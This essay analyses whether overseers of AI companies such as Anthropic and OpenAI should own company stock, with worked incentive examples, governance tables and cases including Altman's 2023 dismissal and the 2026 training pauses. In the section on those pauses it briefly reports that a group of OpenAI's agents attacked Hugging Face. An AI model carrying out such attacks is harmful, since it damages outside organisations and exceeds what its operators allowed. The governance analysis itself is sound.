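At Google, Meta and xAI, the people in charge ordinarily hold company stock. Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta pay outside directors partly in stock, and their founders control most of the votes through shares with extra voting rights. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's share structure with theirs, but none of the three companies has an equivalent of Anthropic's trust. Google owns more than $100 billion of Anthropic stock,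 so Alphabet's directors have a small indirect interest in one of the company's main competitors.

In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for a board committee and an outside auditor. It is unconfirmed whether the accord limits the financial interests that committee members or the auditor can have in the company. If it doesn't, a company could choose people who own its stock for both roles. Stock exchanges allow independent directors to own company stock, and the SEC's ban on auditors owning stock in their clients may not cover someone who audits safety controls.

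The table lists who has power over the two companies and what they stand to gain personally.

| Body | Power | Personal stake | Form of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trustees | Elect a board majority, possibly with the founders' consent for one seat | None | Pay for time and service; amount unconfirmed |
| Anthropic's outside directors | Oversee management; two form the safety and risk committee | Stock from annual grants; total holdings unconfirmed | $100,000 in cash and $325,000 in stock a year, as reported |
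| Anthropic's founders | 50.1% of general votes; can overrule the trust together with employees | About $20 billion each at the offering price, with 80% pledged to charity | For the Amodeis, mostly stock and options: nearly $18 million for Dario and $16.4 million for Daniela in 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation's directors | Appoint and remove the company's directors | Unconfirmed; the Foundation itself held about $167 billion | Unconfirmed |
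| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can stop the release of a model | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI Group's directors | Oversee management | None for Altman at the restructuring; others unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Board committee under the White House accord | Oversight within each company that signed | No financial test confirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Outside auditor under the White House accord | Outside check on each company that signed | No financial test confirmed | Unconfirmed |

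## What the evidence implies for AI company overseers

AI companies are too few, and their arrangements too new, for anyone to measure how owning stock affects the people who oversee them. The findings from banks and ordinary companies apply to an AI company only where it shares the features that made stock ownership affect behavior in those companies.

### Who bears the worst losses

Owning stock encourages gambling at a bank largely because insured depositors supply most of the money. Anthropic, by contrast, has little debt. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to the prospectus figures that thezvi quotes, and it has since raised far more. Its ordinary shares therefore give their owner almost no reason to take a bet that lowers the company's value.

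Anthropic does have large obligations under its cloud-computing contracts. A Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi puts them at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, and the company can't cancel most of them. A company worth more than $1 trillion can manage that. But if its shares lost nine-tenths of their value and it no longer needed the computers, its owners would have little left to lose and might gamble like the owners of a nearly insolvent savings and loan. So an AI company's relations with its creditors are like an ordinary company's while it thrives, but might become like a weak bank's if it starts to fail.

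Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Such harm is closer in kind to DuPont's pollution than to a bank failure, because the victims of the pollution had no contract with the company, but the worst harm from AI could far exceed any company's ability to pay.

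In the earlier examples, the safe plan left shareholders with what they already had. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus says the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI systems to build better ones. If that is right, competition means that caution can also cost shareholders a great deal.

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion. If it releases a new model now, there is a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys the company and does $20 trillion of harm to outsiders. A year of tests would remove that danger, but there is a 20% chance that rivals would take half the company's value. On average, releasing the model loses shareholders $10 billion and outsiders $200 billion, while waiting loses shareholders $100 billion. Waiting is better for society, but an overseer who thinks only of her shares would release the model, even though a disaster would make them worthless.

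### The same grant in different hands

How much an overseer fears a collapse depends on the size of her stake relative to her other wealth. Anthropic's outside directors are due to receive $325,000 of stock a year, starting with the 2027 annual meeting, according to Financial Express. The table compares a founder who has $20 billion of stock with two hypothetical directors who each hold one such grant. Their other wealth is assumed.

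| | Billionaire director | Director with modest savings | Founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company stock | $325,000 | $325,000 | $20 billion |
| Other wealth | $5 billion | $650,000 | $1 billion |
| Stock as a share of wealth | 0.0065% | 33% | 95% |
| Loss if the share price falls 10% | $32,500 | $32,500 | $2 billion |
| That loss as a share of wealth | Under 0.001% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Highest chance of collapse she would accept | 9.1% | 7.5% | 2.9% |

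The last row is for a project that raises the share price by 10% if it succeeds and makes the shares worthless if it fails. It assumes logarithmic utility, as in the earlier examples.

The billionaire is almost disinterested as an overseer, because the grant is too small to make her work harder or resist a delay. The evidence that larger holdings improve oversight therefore hardly applies to her. The same grant could have both effects on the director with modest savings, who resembles the outside directors of ordinary companies.

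The founder is the most careful of the three about a collapse, like the bank managers of the 1890s who owned much of their banks. But she also loses by far the most if a safety delay lowers the share price. She would accept a 2.9% chance of collapse for a 10% gain, and that chance is very high if the collapse comes from a disaster that kills people.

If this founder had pledged 80% of her stock to charity, as Anthropic's founders have, and counted only the $4 billion left, she would accept up to a 4.6% chance of collapse. The pledge means she would give up less money by being cautious, but she would also lose less if the company failed. Few of the executives in the bank and company studies had nearly this much at stake. Even James Cayne's holding in Bear Stearns was worth about a twentieth as much as an Anthropic founder's.

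Options may also work differently at a company whose value has grown so fast. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options in 2024 to buy shares at $1.30 each, Financial Express reports. At the offering price of $83, each option moves almost dollar for dollar with the share price and gains very little from volatility. Rao's options therefore give him nearly the same incentives as shares, so studies of chief executives whose wealth is highly sensitive to volatility (high vega) are a poor guide to what he will do.

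### Selling, and what the share price can reflect

People at AI companies can sell shares long before anyone knows how dangerous their products are. In April 2026, Anthropic arranged for existing holders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, to sell shares at $25.91 each, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026). NPR reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of public trading.

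Those who sold in April received less than a third of the November price, so these sales are not a sign that anyone expected trouble. But the opportunity to sell resembles the one that bank executives had before 2008. The founders' lock-up lasts up to a year, so if a harm takes several years to appear, they could already have sold much of their stock.

Even for an overseer who can never sell, stock provides a financial reason to limit danger only if the share price falls when danger rises. The price should fall for many dangers. If a model helps criminals steal from a bank's customers, investors can expect lawsuits, lost sales and tighter regulation, as they would if an ordinary company's product caused harm.

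An AI company's share price gives almost no warning of the worst dangers, such as AI killing everyone, because no investor can profit from having foreseen that outcome. thezvi makes a related point in comparing Anthropic's bonds with its stock, remarking that the two would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Banks and ordinary companies don't have this problem to the same degree.

Investors can see the cost of caution immediately. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that the share price will react to safety decisions that hurt profits, and that investors will then have reason to press the company. The reaction may be smaller if investors already expect some caution. Anthropic, for example, has warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit.

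### Understanding the danger and stopping it

The losses at Spanish and German banks suggest that overseers need to understand what they oversee. Like a complicated bank, an AI company is hard to understand, and it may be even harder to oversee because its own engineers can't fully explain how its models behave.

Anthropic's trustees are distinguished, but most of their expertise is outside AI safety. Before the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined the trust, Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, wrote in an online discussion that it seemed to cover foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of AI systems. Similarly, thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for general good governance rather than AI safety.

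Few AI companies promise their boards much power to stop a danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies, and nine scored 10% or less for oversight by a board risk committee. OpenAI scored 90%, because its policy allows the board to reverse management's decisions. Anthropic scored 25%, though it has since created a safety and risk committee. At most of the companies, the chief executive kept wide discretion over whether to go ahead. The scores rate written commitments, so they don't show how a board would act when a delay was expensive.

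Owning stock can't give a director expertise or authority. It might give them a reason to learn more, but the financial experts on US bank boards understood the risks better than most, and their banks still took more risk.

### The case for overseers who own stock

Few scholars argue outright that the people who oversee AI safety should own stock. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, comes closest, because he doubts that financially disinterested outsiders will protect the public better than insiders. He distinguishes a conflict problem, when decision-makers put profit ahead of safety, from a competence problem, when they fail to notice the danger. Outsiders may be less prone to conflicts but more likely to overlook dangers. For example, a founder who helped build a model might recognise a warning sign that a trustee would miss.

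Some of the corporate evidence favours letting overseers own stock. Outside directors with larger dollar holdings were more willing to replace the chief executive of a failing company, and companies that paid directors more in equity had fewer share-price crashes. Overseers who own stock also lose money if an accident ruins the company, while those without stock lose at most their fees.

A large stake may also make its holder more patient. OpenAI used to cap the profits that investors and employees could earn, partly so that they would care less about money. Weiss objects that people whose gains are capped have less reason to give up value today for larger gains later, and stricter safety standards may be that kind of investment. An owner who expects to profit from AI for decades has more reason to protect the company's reputation.

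The best reply is that owning stock draws a director's attention mainly to dangers that affect the share price. She has good reason to ask whether a faulty product will drive customers away, but less reason to ask about harm that nobody will trace to the company. If competition makes delay expensive, her stake may even lead her to study a danger carefully and then accept it. A company can also pay overseers in cash for their attention. Each Anthropic trustee receives $400,000 a year, according to Financial Express, close to the $425,000 in cash and stock that the company plans to pay each outside director.

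That reply doesn't resolve the competence problem. Cash can pay a trustee to spend more time on a model's safety tests, but neither cash nor stock can give her a founder's knowledge. An outside director with $325,000 of shares is still an outsider, so the competence argument favours giving insiders a voice more than it favours giving outside overseers shares.

### The case for disinterested overseers

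A disinterested overseer can accept a delay, disclose an embarrassing incident or give up revenue without losing her own money. Tallarita worries that Anthropic's staff are not disinterested, because their wealth depends on the share price. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, extends the concern to the whole industry and argues that employees paid in equity will care more about profit than about a company's social mission. The experiments on disclosure support this concern, since directors who imagined owning stock were more likely to side with management in private.

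Removing overseers' stock ownership leaves open what will motivate them instead. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that benefiting society is too open-ended a goal for a company to reward, and that overseers who appoint their own successors are accountable to nobody. The usual worry is that such overseers will give in to investors and do too little, but Fried and Reiter add that they may also do too much and defeat their own purpose.

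Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed that a board of independent directors who chose their own successors would protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. In July 2021 that board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value during the dispute. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors' decision harmed investors and brought about the result they opposed.

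This is a useful warning, but the evidence is thin. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with overseers of this kind, and Unilever's share price may have fallen partly for other reasons. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Fried and Reiter say they don't know whether OpenAI's arrangement is good for society, and they object mainly to overseers whom nobody can remove. Giving the Ben & Jerry's directors some Unilever shares would probably not have stopped people who were prepared to fight the company in court.

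They also argue that if only one or two AI companies have overseers who will accept lost revenue, competitors will take the opportunities those companies give up. This argument is harder to answer. In the invented example, waiting a year protects the public only if no rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime. Better incentives at one company therefore can't replace rules that apply to all of them, whether or not its overseers own stock.

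### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The best-known test of disinterested overseers at an AI company lasted less than a week. OpenAI's board then consisted of three co-founders (Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three independent directors (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). On November 17, Sutskever and the independent directors turned against Altman, and the board dismissed him as chief executive (The Economist, *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*). In a statement quoted by Fan and Nguyen, the board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

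OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits. NEDonBoard, a British body for company directors, says they also held no equity in OpenAI, though this is less certain for Sutskever than for the independent directors because he was an employee.

Altman's dismissal put OpenAI's valuation of more than $80 billion at risk. Microsoft, venture capital investors and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, pressed the board to reverse it. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and The Importance of Corporate Governance* (Trautman and Foster, 2025) notes that hundreds of highly skilled employees might have quit.

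A good overseer needs both the willingness to act and the power to prevail. OpenAI's directors were willing to act, and owning no stock probably made that easier, because someone with most of her savings in the company would have had a strong reason to hesitate. But their legal authority to dismiss Altman was not enough to prevail, because other people controlled the money, computers and staff the company needed to exist. Weiss warns more generally that overseers who share the public's interests may still give in if the company would otherwise fail.

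Fried and Reiter see Altman's dismissal as another case of overseers defeating their own purpose, since the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety later left to start possible competitors. That judgment assumes that the directors acted to protect safety, but the board's stated reason was Altman's lack of candour, and directors who own stock also dismiss chief executives they don't trust. This one case can't show how directors with stock would have handled the same facts.

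Employees' stock may matter as much as the overseers' own. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of equity at the listing. That is an average of about $44 million each, or no more than about $17 million if the estimate includes the founders' shares. A trustee who tried to stop a profitable release might therefore face even more pressure than OpenAI's directors did.

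The trust's opponents could also dissolve it legally if all seven founders agreed and a majority of shareholders with voting rights approved, according to NPR. A single founder could therefore block the dissolution, but the trustees would have no way to stop it if those conditions were met.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies have since shown that they will sometimes stop work for safety reasons. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause that summer in some training of its latest models, after a group of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It paused training again in September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a pause of several weeks in some of its higher-risk training.

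Altman reportedly had no equity when OpenAI restructured, but the OpenAI Foundation had an enormous stake. Anthropic's founders had billions of dollars at stake, while its trustees had nothing. Since both companies paused despite these different arrangements, the pauses don't show that either arrangement makes caution more likely. The pauses also followed embarrassing security incidents, after which governments and customers were watching closely. No one has confirmed whether directors, trustees or executives made the decisions to pause.

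Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict its Mythos model is similarly ambiguous. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders helped to delay the model's release, but at a time when they felt ahead of their competitors. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the test will come when serving the public becomes costly. The most informative case would be one in which the trustees wanted to stop a release that the founders and most employees supported, and a rival was about to overtake the company.

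Even then, outsiders would have to know who ordered the stop and what it covered. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* distinguishes a company's decision to halt work on its next model, under a rule it accepted in advance, from a government order to withdraw a model already in use. The paper says Anthropic received such an order in June 2026. The two might look the same to customers, but outsiders could learn about the company's overseers only from the first.

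### Four ways to arrange the stakes

An AI company could give stock to all its overseers or to none of them. It could also have disinterested trustees choose directors who own stock, as Anthropic does, or hold back part of the overseers' pay and cancel it if a safety failure occurs.

| Design | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stock for all | Attention to management and to dangers that lower the share price | Every overseer loses money when a safety decision is costly |
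| Stock for none | Freedom to accept delay, disclosure and lost revenue | Little financial reason to work hard, and possibly little knowledge |
| Disinterested trustees choose directors with stock | Attention from directors, with some restraint from those who appoint them | The trustees may be unable to prevail over founders and shareholders |
| Deferred pay lost after a safety failure | Fear of the failures that the rule covers | Someone must define, detect and admit a failure |

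Listed companies usually give stock to all their directors. This arrangement has the most evidence behind it if the aim is to oversee managers for shareholders. It is a poor choice for a committee whose job is to stop a dangerous release, because every member would lose money by stopping it.

Barring stock ownership is practical for a board or a safety committee, but hardly for a whole company. Weiss warns that unusual structures may deter the investors and skilled staff that AI companies need. A board without stock would therefore still oversee executives and engineers who own a lot of it. To be useful, the board would need well-paid members with enough time, its own technical staff and the authority to see test results before a release.

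Under Anthropic's design, directors' stock grants may matter less than who can reappoint the directors. If a safety delay lowers the share price by 10%, a director with one annual grant of $325,000 loses $32,500, while a director who loses her seat gives up $425,000 a year. At first, a director who depends on the income therefore has more reason to please the trust than to protect the share price. After ten grants at an unchanged price, she would have $3.25 million of stock, and the same fall would cost her $325,000. A limit on how much stock directors can accumulate would keep the potential loss on their shares small compared with the loss of a seat, though it would make no difference to a billionaire, who doesn't depend on the income.

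Directors' loyalties also depend on law and habit. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* observed in 2023 that directors chosen by the trust would have responsibilities to shareholders but would not easily forget who had nominated them. The design works only if the trustees keep the power to choose directors. Before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. The prospectus has answered some questions about the trust's powers, but nobody has yet seen the trust win a serious dispute. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by people who helped design it, describes the trust as "a kind of modest experiment".

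Deferred cash, unlike stock, has no upside. Suppose a director has $1.625 million of it, the value of five annual grants, and would lose it all in a serious safety failure. If she approves a release with a 1% chance of such a failure, she loses $16,250 on average and gains nothing if the release succeeds. If she held the same amount in stock, and the release would either raise the price by 10% or make the shares worthless, she would gain about $145,000 on average by approving it.

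A director who loses pay if a release goes wrong, and gains nothing if it goes well, has a reason to be cautious even when the sum is small. But that director also has a reason to reject every risky release, including those whose benefits to the public far exceed their dangers. And if directors lose pay whenever a failure becomes known, they have a reason to hide it. A company could reduce that temptation by having an outside body judge failures, and by cancelling more pay when directors conceal a failure than when they report it promptly.
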